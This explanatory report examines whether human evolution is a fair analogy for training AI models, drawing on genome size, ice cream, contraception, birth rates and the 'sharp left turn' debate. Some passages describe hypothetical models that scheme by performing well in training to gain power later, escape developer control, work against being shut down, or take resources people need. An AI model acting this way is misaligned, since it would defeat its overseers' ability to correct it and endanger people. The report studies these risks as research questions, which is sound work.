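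Early humans also had no way to learn from their senses that genes exist, let alone which actions spread them. To care about genetic fitness, they would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of everything that affects its spread. Hubinger and colleagues argue that such a model would have taken up a lot of the genome, because experience could not have filled in the details. A liking for sweet food takes up little of it, because the senses detect sweetness directly.

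The AI researcher Quintin Pope goes further in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), arguing that selection could not have tied ancestral humans' rewards to inclusive genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. People who lack a concept cannot differ in how much they care about it, so selection had no variation to act on.

Ancestral humans had no concept of genes, which explains why people don't value them. It explains less well why people don't try to have as many surviving descendants as possible, because ancestral humans knew what children and grandchildren were. The economists' models offer some other reasons, such as that one person has too few offspring to learn from.

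The human genome is too small to list all the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for growing a brain instead. It has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, for a total of about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares this with the size of a list of the brain's connections. Picking out one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so a list of 100 trillion connections would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

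The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) and concludes that people learn almost everything they know after birth. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as versatile as a person.) He later added that a count of synapses overstates how much a brain stores, since 100 trillion of them in a perfectly regular grid would hold no information. He thinks his conclusion holds even on very conservative assumptions.

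The genome limits how much selection can specify, but a goal need not take up much of it. T1R2, one of the two proteins that form the sweet taste receptor, has 839 amino acids. Each takes three letters of DNA to encode, so the whole protein takes less than a millionth of the genome. Connecting a reward to an idea is harder. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that a brain forms its concepts after birth, in places the genome cannot specify in advance. Taste nerves run to roughly the same part of the brainstem in everyone, but a person's idea of nutrition has no fixed location.

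In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare early humans to squirrels, which had to get through the winter long before they could have understood why storing nuts helps. Like Samuelson and Swinkels, they argue that selection could shape a taste far more easily than it could give people an understanding of nutrition.

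Their account leaves out an evolved check on the taste for sugar. In 2008, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues studied mice that could not taste sweetness because of a mutation. The mice still learned to prefer sugar water to plain water, but not water with sucralose, a sweetener without calories. Evidently, some process after swallowing measures energy and rewards the animal for it. Selection therefore also produced a reward for something closer to nutrition than sweetness is, but through another sensor rather than a concept of nutrition.

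Several of these obstacles do not apply to machine learning. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has a much wider information bottleneck than natural selection. Pope points out that modern AI systems encounter human values directly in their training data, so they can form the concept that early humans lacked.

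An agent can have a concept without adopting it as a goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward whenever a lamp is on. The agent can turn on the lamp only by pressing a button, and the light follows ten seconds later. The delay lets an observer work out that the reward comes from the lamp and not from the button. But an agent whose goal is to press buttons behaves exactly like one whose goal is light, so training rewards both equally, just as in the maze with red doors.

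People today understand genes, and few have made spreading them their main aim, but this is only weak evidence for the point about the lamp. Selection has had at most a few generations to act on people who know about genes, whereas a developer can keep training a model long after it understands what the developer wants.

### Which process corresponds to training

So far, this report has compared evolution to training and the brain to the trained model. Byrnes, Pope and Turner prefer to compare training to what a person learns in one lifetime. In Byrnes's version, the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write to train an agent to play Pac-Man, the adult corresponds to the trained agent, and natural selection corresponds to the programmers.

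| In machine learning | If evolution is like training | If a lifetime of learning is like training |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Nobody | Natural selection |
| Training code and reward function | No clear counterpart | The genome, and the learning rules and inborn rewards it builds |
| Training | Selection over many generations | Learning from experience |
| Score that training improves | Inclusive genetic fitness | Pleasure, relief from pain and other inborn rewards |
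| Trained model | A human brain with its drives | An adult's knowledge, habits and wants |

Byrnes argued against the idea that people will build AGI by using an automated search to find a learning algorithm they do not understand, much as evolution produced the brain's. Automated search suits programs that are quick to run but too complicated to write by hand, such as those that recognise trucks in photographs. But learning algorithms are slow to run and rest on a few simple principles, and people have always designed them. If each candidate algorithm needed months to build up an understanding of the world, programmers would inspect the results and debug the code rather than wait for thousands of trials.

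Byrnes wrote that he had no idea which route would make safe AGI easier, and that he expected very difficult inner alignment problems with both.

Other writers apply the comparison to values and draw more optimistic conclusions. *IABIED Book Review* (2026), a LessWrong review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes Pope's argument that AI training is closer to human learning than to evolution, so most intuitions about AI goals should come from human learning. Pope also notes that human evolution happened only once, whereas researchers can study billions of people who are learning now. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that training gives more control than evolution does. Selection can influence motives only as far as genes can, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter, much as learning changes the brain's connections. They think this makes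 the results of training far more predictable than those of evolution. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and wrote the essay in reply to people who say that such work will destroy the world.

There are also arguments for comparing training to evolution rather than to learning within a lifetime. A newborn has inherited a great deal, whereas a network usually starts with random weights and gets everything from training. Zador remarks that it would be about as accurate, or inaccurate, to call the supervised learning of neural networks "supervised evolution". Buckman goes further in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, reserving the term "learning" for what a trained language model does with the examples in its prompt, while its weights stay the same.

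Part of the disagreement is about how people come to have their motives. In a reply to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question CuriousApe11 (2023) posted on LessWrong, Byrnes wrote that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including its reward function. He contrasted this with a school of thought that considers learning within a lifetime less important. He placed Steven Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby in that school and thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to it. Evolution is an informative comparison if selection specifies human motives in detail, because fitness then shapes motives directly. If people instead build most of their motives out of a few inborn rewards, the way rewards lead to motives matters more.

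Training methods can also have two levels. *IABIED Book Review* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well with that reward model. The reviewer compares the first stage to evolution, which produces an animal's inborn rewards, and the second to the animal's lifetime. The comparison is loose, because the reward model learns directly from human judgements, whereas selection shapes inborn rewards only through differences in how many offspring animals leave.

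A lifetime is an imperfect match for training too, because people never stop learning. Byrnes emphasises that a person learns during a conversation and uses what they have learned a few minutes later. GPT-3, the language model he uses for comparison, had fixed weights after training. A person has no clear equivalent of the switch from training to use, which is when we would expect trouble based on the analogy.

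The better comparison depends on the purpose. Gradient descent works more like human learning than like evolution, since human learning also changes the connections that produce behaviour, but it is closer to evolution in how much it has to create.

### Two explanations of ice cream

In 2007, Yudkowsky wrote in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* that a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. The taste buds that once led people to scarce calories have stayed the same, but calories have become harmful in rich countries.

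If evolution is like training, the taste for sugar is a case of a goal failing to carry over to new conditions. Sweet and fatty foods were nourishing where humans evolved, and selection produced people who wanted those tastes. Their intelligence did carry over, and they used it to build dairy farms, sugar refineries and freezers. These let them get the tastes in quantities that no longer served the purpose for which selection had favoured the desire. On this account, ice cream is like the red objects in the maze with blue doors.

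If a lifetime of learning is like training, the learning has worked correctly. A child tastes ice cream, inborn circuits respond to the sugar and fat, and the child learns to want more of what was rewarded. Any fault lies in the reward, which is given for sweetness when rewarding nourishment would have served fitness better. This looks more like a failure of outer alignment, in which a programmer specifies the wrong objective. Natural selection corresponds to the programmer here. Pope has argued that the example therefore does not illustrate a failure in reinforcement learning that matters for alignment.

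On that account, training and goals would be mismatched when people do not pursue their own rewards. Pope's example is that most people would refuse to press a button that stimulated their reward circuits as strongly as possible if it also killed someone they loved. They learned to care about that person partly through reward, but now they care about the person and not the reward. He considers this misalignment fairly benign, because people's eventual values have a lot in common with the experiences they found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up fond of dogs is unlikely to want a future without dogs, however powerful they become.

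The two explanations describe the same events but have different implications for developers. If the taste for ice cream shows a goal failing to carry over, even a perfect reward might produce a model with the wrong goal. If it shows a reward working as built, developers should concentrate on choosing the right reward.

The reward from eating ice cream does not fully explain why people like it, because somebody made the first ice cream before anyone had tasted it. That person knew other sweet and cold foods and presumably expected the combination to be good. People can therefore plan to make something that has never rewarded them, and the reward confirms the plan only afterwards. A model with fixed weights could also make such a plan.

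Ice cream is also a weaker example than it looks, because the base objective is fitness, not health. Much of the harm from a rich diet, such as heart disease, comes after the age at which most people have children. The example clearly shows that taste has separated from nutrition, but not that people who eat ice cream leave fewer descendants. Contraception is a more direct test of whether human behavior has diverged from fitness.

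### Whether anyone could have predicted it

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases a further claim by Yudkowsky and Soares, that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained reveals little about what it will want in other conditions. In their book's example, aliens study early humans and try to guess what the humans' descendants will eat. The aliens know that human taste buds respond to energy-rich food and to salt, so they might predict raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but they would not predict ice cream.

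Sucralose, which the mice did not learn to prefer, is another of the book's examples. According to AI Frontiers (2025), selection did not directly create a desire for calories but favoured people who enjoyed the taste of sugar, and their descendants invented a substance with the taste but none of the energy. The book then imagines a chatbot called Mink, whose developers train it to delight users and keep them paying. According to *IABIED Book Review*, the book suggests that Mink might prefer a zero-calorie version of a delighted user, such as strings of gibberish that no user ever typed during its training, just as our ancestors never tasted sucralose.

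In *And it was surprisingly good*, a blogger describes testing the claim about bear fat by serving it with honey and salt to about ten people at a writing retreat. Six of them rated the snack and ice cream out of ten in a survey, and both averaged 8.5. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one rated them equally. The blogger called the sample very biased, since it consisted of people who had wanted to try bear fat and who were comparing a novelty in front of them with ice cream from memory.

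Yudkowsky replied that the snack is not popular in supermarkets, and asked why nobody was betting on its commercial success if a third of the people who try it like it better than ice cream. But the aliens were right about what people would enjoy. He is judging them instead on what companies would sell, which they got wrong and which also depends on how hard it is to farm bears.

A commenter argued that even the commercial outcome was not so hard to foresee, because people mass-produce what is easy to mass-produce, such as cream from domesticated herbivores and sugar from plants. The commenter added that cream is easier to digest in quantity than pure fat because it mixes with water. Others replied that this is easy to work out for someone who already knows about ice cream. One asked for a similar prediction about something the commenter did not already know, but nobody in the discussion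 tested this.

The dispute depends heavily on how detailed a prediction has to be. The prediction that humans would like "something fatty, sweet and salty" was right. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly objects that almost all organisms have quite normal preferences. People like ice cream but not jet fuel, which is also full of chemical energy. A developer would be relieved to know that a model's eventual preferences will resemble its training rewards as closely as ice cream resembles fruit and fat. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a world arranged to promote something that only resembles human welfare could still have no people in it.

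Sucralose supports their argument better, because the general description fails there too. Someone who expected people to want energy would not have predicted a sweetener that provides none. Knowing about the sweet receptor, they could have predicted that people would enjoy whatever activated it and that cats would not, but they could not easily have named the substance. The usual story is that chemists discovered sucralose's sweetness in 1976, when a researcher misheard a request to test a compound and tasted it.

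An observer who knows only about fitness can therefore predict little about which foods humans will like, but could predict quite a lot if they also knew about taste receptors. Developers are in a better position than the aliens because they know the reward they use in training. But they know much less about which features of the training a model has come to value, and they couldn't work this out from any amount of information about the reward.

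People built the analogy from the human case, so its correct description of human appetites does not count as a successful prediction.

### A designer called Ev

Byrnes tells a version of the story that keeps the warning but replaces evolution with a demigod named Ev. She designs humans on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm so that they can understand the world during their lives. Then she adds inborn drives, each for a sensible reason. Pain discourages injury, and a sweetness detector on the tongue, adjusted for hunger, encourages them to eat sugary food. She tests her humans on the savannah, fixes some problems and leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

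Someone who had designed the human brain to survive and reproduce would find much of the result strange. Some people plan their lives by astrology. The drive to explore now keeps people indoors playing video games, and the taste for sugar has led to ice cream and cola. Some people dislike their evolved drives and take drugs to change them, such as Ozempic to reduce appetite.

In this version, Ev stands for AI developers, human learning for training, and adults for AGIs. Leaving humanity alone stands for a time, which Byrnes considers likely, when AGIs act on their own and invent technology without detailed human knowledge or approval. He concludes that even developers who design an AI's drives carefully should expect to be surprised by what it ends up wanting, particularly once it can create options that did not exist when they designed it.

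In the story, Ev's humans learn as she intended, from rewards she chose, and still end up far from her goal, so comparing training to a lifetime of learning does not remove the problem. Ev can also think ahead, so the objection that evolution is blind does not apply to her.

Ev's mistake, however, was to stop watching. If she had noticed the first sugar refinery, she could have changed the sweetness detector or given people a drive that depended on how well nourished they were. Developers can revise the reward or retrain a model that goes wrong, as long as they notice in time and the model does not prevent them. Selection also revises human drives, but this takes thousands of years, and people can now change their food supply within a lifetime.

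## Contraception and falling birth rates

Contraception lets people have sex without reproducing. It is a more direct example than ice cream because reproduction is much closer than nutrition to what natural selection favours. As Yudkowsky noted in *Thou Art Godshatter*, people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and the brain rewards sex whether or not it could lead to a child. People who use the evolution analogy often cite contraception as proof that humans are misaligned with the base objective. Critics of this argument point out that the human population has nevertheless reached eight billion.

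### How far birth rates have fallen

The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current birth rates. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations put the world average at about 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990 and about 5 in the 1960s. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself, and more than half of countries are below that. Nearly a fifth, including China, Italy, Spain and South Korea, are below 1.4. The UN expected the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then shrink.

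Women in earlier societies had more births but lost many of the children. The demographer Nancy Howell found that !Kung women, foragers in southern Africa, averaged about 4.7 births. Since the human population barely grew over most of prehistory, the average woman must have had only about two children who lived to have children themselves. A woman today whose two children both grow up and become parents has about the same reproductive success. But she could probably have raised several more children, while few foragers could have done so.

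### Whether small families pay off later

A small family might still be good for fitness if its children do well enough to leave more descendants in the end. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They found evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children did, so a count of births alone could overstate her fitness.

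In a 1995 study, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues used interviews with 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether men with a moderate number of children had the most grandchildren. The men with the most children had the most grandchildren. Children from smaller families got more education and earned more, but they did not make up for their smaller numbers by having more children of their own.

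In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012), Goodman, Koupil and Lawson criticised the earlier work for following only one generation of offspring and for using possibly biased samples, such as men approached at service stations. They studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace all their biological descendants to the end of 2009.

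By then essentially all the children and grandchildren had been born, but many of the great-grandchildren had not. So Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, based on the descendant's age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member and summed the results. For example, a granddaughter expected to have one more child adds 0.25 to her grandparent's score.

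The people in the cohort had 1.7 children on average. Their estimated fitness rose linearly with the number of children they had, even for the largest families, so someone with four children could expect roughly twice the genetic contribution of someone with two. The correlation between number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84. Part of that is arithmetic, since a person with no children cannot have grandchildren, but arithmetic does not explain why the relationship was linear. Fitness would have risen less with each additional child if large families had harmed the next generation's chances of reproducing.

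Growing up in a small family did have other advantages. Compared with people from families of one or two children, those from families of seven or more had school marks 0.33 standard deviations lower and incomes 0.21 standard deviations lower. The advantage of a small family was greatest when parents were already well off, and some of it lasted for generations. But people from the largest families had slightly higher estimated fitness, by 0.12 standard deviations.

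Goodman and colleagues studied one part of Sweden, a country with a strong welfare state, and they had no genetic data. Their estimate also assumes that the birth and death rates of 2009 will continue. In 1999, James Boone and Karen Kessler proposed one version of the theory that small families leave more descendants in the long run. They argued that high status helps a family line survive rare disasters, when poorer families die out. The study could not test this because Sweden had no famine between 1915 and 2009.

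If small families do not maximise fitness, they need another explanation, and *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists several hypotheses. One, called adaptive lag, is that contraception has separated sex from reproduction faster than selection could respond. The Swedish cohort suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The cohort's youngest members were 35 when Sweden approved the contraceptive pill in 1964, so its members had most of their children without the pill and still averaged fewer than two.

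Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) argue instead that people evolved to seek wealth and status and to balance family size against them, because in the past those advantages led to more surviving children. In a modern economy, education raises wages, so parents invest more in each child and have fewer. They also delay having children in order to study, and they can spend money on consumer goods. As a result, they have fewer children and more wealth than would maximise fitness. This explanation fits the analogy better than contraception does, because people pursue a proxy, status, at the expense of the reproductive success it used to bring.

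### People who know about fitness and do not pursue it

The analogy also concerns what people want, which birth rates don't directly measure. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) argues that people don't try to maximise fitness even when they understand it, and regularly trade it off against other things.

Soares supports this with thought experiments. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that is better at the same jobs, such as leading you to safe places with plenty of food. The module would also make up for any attractiveness you lost along with your taste for art. Someone whose only goal was fitness would accept, but Soares expects most people to refuse. He also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children moved from bodies with genomes to silicon. In the last thought experiment, the offer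 is to kill you and replace you with something that uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible.

People who make this argument often cite sperm donation. A donor can, with little effort, have many more children than he could raise. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered one man to stop donating after he had fathered at least 550 children. Yet few men donate, even among those who know what fitness is. If many men had fitness as their goal, sperm banks would have more volunteers than they could accept.

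*Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a reply to Soares, treats an optimiser as an agent that makes its best attempt at a target, perhaps through proxies. By that standard, a devoted parent could count as a mediocre fitness maximiser. A commenter answered that parents care about their children for the children's own sake. That care may have evolved because it spread genes, but this does not make spreading genes the parents' reason. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser supports the commenter, because parents have their children in mind, not their genes.

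The thought experiments therefore show that fitness is not most people's goal. They are weaker evidence of how poorly people's behavior promotes it. Soares concedes that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, since such a change would probably have evolved already. This holds better for ancestral conditions than for modern ones, in which a mild desire to donate sperm would greatly increase a man's fitness.

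Soares distinguishes all this from the more controversial claim that a future run by an AI would not be particularly good if the AI valued goodness only as much as people value fitness. He argues that two goals can favor the same choices among ordinary options but different choices at the extremes. Parents' love and the spread of their genes went together on the savannah, but choosing to have silicon children would separate them completely. An AI with far more options than people have could separate its goals from human welfare in the same way. Birth rates cannot settle this argument because it concerns what happens when options multiply.

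### Counting gene copies

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI alignment, came to the opposite conclusion in 2023. He argued that the score matters, whatever individuals are thinking, and that humans score extraordinarily high. More than eight billion humans are alive, compared with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, a ratio of over 10,000 to one. If human intelligence had broken the link with reproduction, he would expect to find species that became intelligent and then died out because they stopped having children. He knows of none, although he admits that people would not be here to look if this had happened to their ancestors.

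Cannell does not think it matters that many individuals leave no descendants. Humans have several overlapping motives for having children, and if one fails in some people, others make up for it. A few people seem to pursue fitness deliberately, and their genes would spread if the other motives failed too often. He also objects to comparing people's fitness with the theoretical maximum. A billionaire who owns less than 1% of the world's wealth has still succeeded at getting rich, and the usual fear about AI is that it will kill everyone, not that it will deliver less than 1% of the best possible future.

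One objection is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than non-carriers but takes resources from everyone else, which cuts everyone's offspring by 20% once the whole species carries it. The gene still spreads to every member, and each then leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many offspring as before, so a previously stable population shrinks by 12% a generation. The size of the human population is therefore a result of selection in a particular environment, not the criterion by which genes were selected.

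Judging humans' evolutionary success by their population also gives different answers at different dates. The population was growing rapidly in 1960 and 2024, but it might be shrinking in 2100. Several of Cannell's critics expect advanced technology to replace DNA-based life or reduce it to a small share of all life. The human population could then eventually fall close to zero, even though humans looked successful by this measure for thousands of years.

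Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many agents, each at least slightly aligned, whose other goals conflict and partly cancel out. Eight billion people with different genes and upbringings may fit that description, but a million copies of one model would not, because they would all have the same faults. In a later dialogue, someone asked him about a single powerful AI that cared about human welfare only as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having descendants, and he said he would not count that as a success. He compared it to one medieval person taking over the world by magic, and put the chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness at between 50% and 90%.

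### Fitness as a measure of selection

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI, argued in 2023 that both sides misunderstand what selection was doing. In his view, selection favours particular traits, and which ones depends on the environment. Dark peppered moths spread in English cities when soot blackened the surfaces they rested on, and pale ones came back when the air cleared. Fitness only measures how strongly selection is favouring a trait at the time.

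Sotala illustrates this with someone who breeds moths for a pale colour. The breeder starts with 100 moths and lets all 36 of the palest moths breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. If each chosen moth passes on 100 gene copies, the pale gene variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark one from 80 to 2,600, so their fitnesses are 45 and 32.5. But it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming for fitness rather than pale moths.

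This changes what counts as misalignment in people. Selection favoured desires to have sex, have children and look after them, along with many desires that have nothing to do with reproduction. Sotala thinks that people still have these desires and weigh them against one another much as their ancestors did. People also limited the size of their families before they had contraception. Ethnographers found that the Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and in one study of the Ayoreo in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers generally have smaller families than farmers because children are a burden to foragers but useful workers on farms. On this view, people in rich countries have few children because they weigh the advantages and disadvantages in the same way as their ancestors, but under new conditions. Sotala also cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of people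 neither had nor wanted children, so the other 78% either had children or wanted them.

He concludes that the human case, if it is evidence about AI at all, is weak evidence that trained goals carry over robustly. Selection favoured caring for offspring, and people still care for them even though human capabilities have grown enormously. Developers who trained a model to care about people would be in a similar position, except that they could keep their selection criterion constant, while nature's changes.

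A commenter replied that selection favoured dark moths because birds caught fewer of them, so survival and reproduction are closer to being the target than darkness is. The breeder, by contrast, chooses the colour first, and that choice determines which moths reproduce. The commenter also said that people who use the analogy worry that the same drives now have different consequences, and that none of them thinks people's drives have suddenly changed.

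Sotala agrees with that version of the argument but rejects a stronger one, in which the human case gives good reason to expect an AI to end up doing something unrecognisable. The facts about birth rates support him. People in rich countries have fewer children than would maximise their fitness, but most still want children and look after the ones they have.

### What each measure would mean for a trained model

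The three writers mostly agree about what people do but disagree about which measure to use. Each measure corresponds to a different worry about a model.

| Measure | How humans do | The same result in a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gene copies now | Over 8 billion people | The model produces a great deal of what its developers wanted |
| Copies compared with what was possible | The Swedish cohort averaged 1.7 children, far below the best number | The model produces much less than it could and spends its effort on other things |
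| Stated motives | Almost nobody aims at fitness | The model understands its training objective but has other goals |
| Selected traits | Most people still want children | The model keeps the habits and concerns that training rewarded |

A developer who cares only about total output could accept a model with the wrong goals, as long as the output continues. Population counts support that attitude only for the period they cover.

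A low score relative to what was possible may or may not be dangerous. A couple who have two children and spend the rest of their money on travel do no harm to the copies of their genes that already exist. An AI that gave people a little of what they wanted and used everything else for its own purposes might take the land and energy that people need to live. The human shortfall does not show whether an AI's shortfall is more likely to be harmless or harmful.

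People's stated motives are weak evidence about a model that keeps training after it understands its objective, because people learned about genes too recently for selection to have had much effect since. Selected traits can persist after they stop being useful, so developers have a practical reason to look closely at the behaviour they reward. If they reward a model for pleasing its users, they should expect it to keep doing so even when this no longer helps.

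### If selection continued

Low birth rates may be temporary if the tendency to have children is partly inherited. In 1999, Hans-Peter Kohler and colleagues found that genes influenced family size among Danish twins, more strongly in some generations than in others. Brendan Zietsch and colleagues reported in 2014 that the same genes influence how many children and grandchildren people in Sweden have. Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated in 2015 that common genetic variants account for about 10% of the variation in how many children women have.

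The covariance rule from the Price equation gives a rough idea of what 10% would do. Suppose people have two children on average, with a variance of 2. People with large families contribute more of the next generation, so the average child has parents with three children, one more than the average for all adults. If one tenth of that difference is heritable, the next generation will have

$$\Delta\bar{n} = h^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(n)}{\bar{n}} = 0.1 \times \frac{2}{2} = 0.1$$

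more children per person, where n is the number of children and h² is the heritable share. In roughly one generation since 1990, the world's fertility rate has fallen by one whole child, ten times as much in the other direction. Selection could still win in the long run if conditions stopped changing. Jason Collins and Lionel Page made a similar assumption in 2019, when they added heritable fertility to population forecasts. In their model, fertility in rich countries rises again instead of levelling off, because a growing share of people come from large families.

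This does not mean people would come to want children more. A gene can increase family size by making its carriers leave school early or forget to take the pill. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that genetic variants associated with longer schooling had become slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, because carriers tended to have fewer children. The physical ability to have children may even decline, since being able to have ten is little advantage when most couples want two. *Current global status of male reproductive health* suggests that weaker selection on high-fertility genes and the growth of assisted conception may keep genes for poor fertility in the population.

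Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, takes the idea much further. He imagines freezing human technology at its current level and letting selection run for a vastly longer time, then asks what kind of people would dominate:

- people who value inclusive genetic fitness for its own sake
- people who value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible
- people with other long-term goals who spread their genes in order to gain power for those goals later, such as members of a movement who have large families so that their descendants can one day run the country

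He is interested in what training would do to a model that understands its own training but whose goals do not yet earn the highest reward. The first two groups stand for models that want what training rewards or something that closely matches it. The members of the movement stand for schemers, models that perform well in training to gain power later. He asks which of these types would be easiest for training to produce from the original model.

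Carlsmith notes that people already value children and flourishing families, so a small change might be enough to make them want as many children as possible. But modest, short-term values can also grow into ambitious, long-term ones, and a very wide range of ambitious goals would give people a reason to have large families. He finds it plausible that ideological groups with long time horizons would come to dominate, and says that many of the groups closest to maximising reproduction today seem to be somewhat like this.

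He has no firm prediction and lists several ways the comparison could mislead. Selection affects people's values only through their genomes. Ideas and customs also spread among people and affect who has children. Nothing in the human case clearly corresponds to a model's chance to escape its developers' control. He suggests bringing the comparison closer to machine learning by imagining selection that acts on whole brains that already contain the concept of fitness. If selection had worked this way from the beginning, people might have very different values by now.

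Longer selection would therefore probably raise the score without revealing the motive behind it. Parents who want many children for their own sake and members of a movement who want future voters could have families of the same size for thousands of years. An observer who counted only descendants could not tell the two groups apart until the movement had enough members to take power or found a way to spread its ideas without having children.

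## The rapid growth of human culture

Human brains have changed little in the past 50,000 years, but in that time people have gone from stone tools to Moon landings. Some alignment researchers expect AI to go through something similar, in which its abilities suddenly extend to new domains but its alignment does not. Soares called this predicted event the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), and the Alignment Forum's entry *Sharp Left Turn* defines it in much the same way. Under this definition, rapid progress by a model that stayed aligned would not count as a sharp left turn.

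### The argument from human history

Yudkowsky made the same argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He and Soares reason roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection shaped apes slowly, by favouring genes that spread. The apes could not reason about fitness, but their drives served it.
2. One lineage became intelligent enough to succeed in domains for which selection had never prepared it. People reached the Moon without many generations in which the worst rocket engineers died childless.
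3. This took very little time by the standards of natural selection.
4. People's attachment to fitness did not extend in the same way, and they invented condoms.
5. Training also builds general abilities without fixing what a model wants. At some point a model's abilities will therefore extend far beyond its training, and its alignment will not.

The fifth step depends on abilities and goals behaving differently. Yudkowsky argues that they do because a model with false beliefs about the world makes bad predictions, which training corrects, while a model with the wrong goal gets no correction as long as it behaves well in training, like the agent in the maze with red doors. Soares adds that training on many different tasks leads models to the same ways of thinking accurately, but nothing comparable moves their goals towards those of their developers. He also expects general ability to undo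 some earlier alignment. For example, a model trained to accept being shut down may work out that it cannot achieve its goals once it is off.

Soares does not mean that an AI would have to redesign itself repeatedly. Humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

His prediction is hard to test in advance. He does not count a language model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, because a model can predict what people approve of without having it as a goal. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, but admits sceptics will probably remain sceptical until it is too late, because he thinks most of the early evidence is already available.

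### Pope's arithmetic

Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which won first prize in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. He accepts that human abilities jumped, but attributes the jump to a peculiarity of evolution. Animals learn all their lives, but they pass on their genes and almost nothing they have learned. Culture let humans pass on some of their learning, so it began to accumulate across generations.

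Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \times 10^9$$

updates per generation, which he gives as about 1.2 billion. Selection makes one. If culture keeps one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it keeps the equivalent of about 126,000 brain updates for each update by selection. Pope rounds this to 100,000 and concludes that culture advances about that many times faster than genetic evolution.

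All three inputs are assumptions. The length of a generation is the safest, and a more realistic 27 years would change little. "Two updates a second" is harder to assess, because Pope does not define an update and a brain changes at many synapses at once. He offers the share that culture keeps as a deliberately low guess. The conclusion survives large errors in that share:

| Share of learning that culture keeps | Speed of culture relative to genetic change |
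|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 times |
| 1 in 100 million | 13 times |
| 1 in 1.26 billion | The same |

The figure of 126,000 also implicitly assumes that one brain update is worth as much as one generation of selection. Pope thinks an update is probably worth more, because brains learn by a better method. But many brain updates record things useless to anyone else, such as where somebody left a basket, while a generation of selection tests every genome in the population. If a generation of selection were worth 1,000 brain updates, the figure would fall to 126.

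The calculation also covers only how fast culture grows once it exists, not how suddenly it began. If the share that people passed on had risen from one in a billion to one in 10,000 over two million years, progress would have sped up gradually.

### Whether AI training has the same bottleneck

Pope argues that AI training has no equivalent of death after every step, because each step of gradient descent starts from the weights the previous step produced. To reproduce the human jump by the same mechanism, he says, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose own training signal leaves out human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to a car company using landmines as hubcaps, where other carmakers would have nothing to learn from the explosions.

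Pope cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method of training with an inner and an outer loop. It used 10 to 40 times more computing power in the inner loop than in the outer one. A later paper removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance. Pope therefore thought a billionfold disparity between the loops was very unlikely.

When developers train a new model from scratch, they discard the work done in training earlier ones. Pope thinks reusing that work would help only a little, because each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about 11% as much as the newest.

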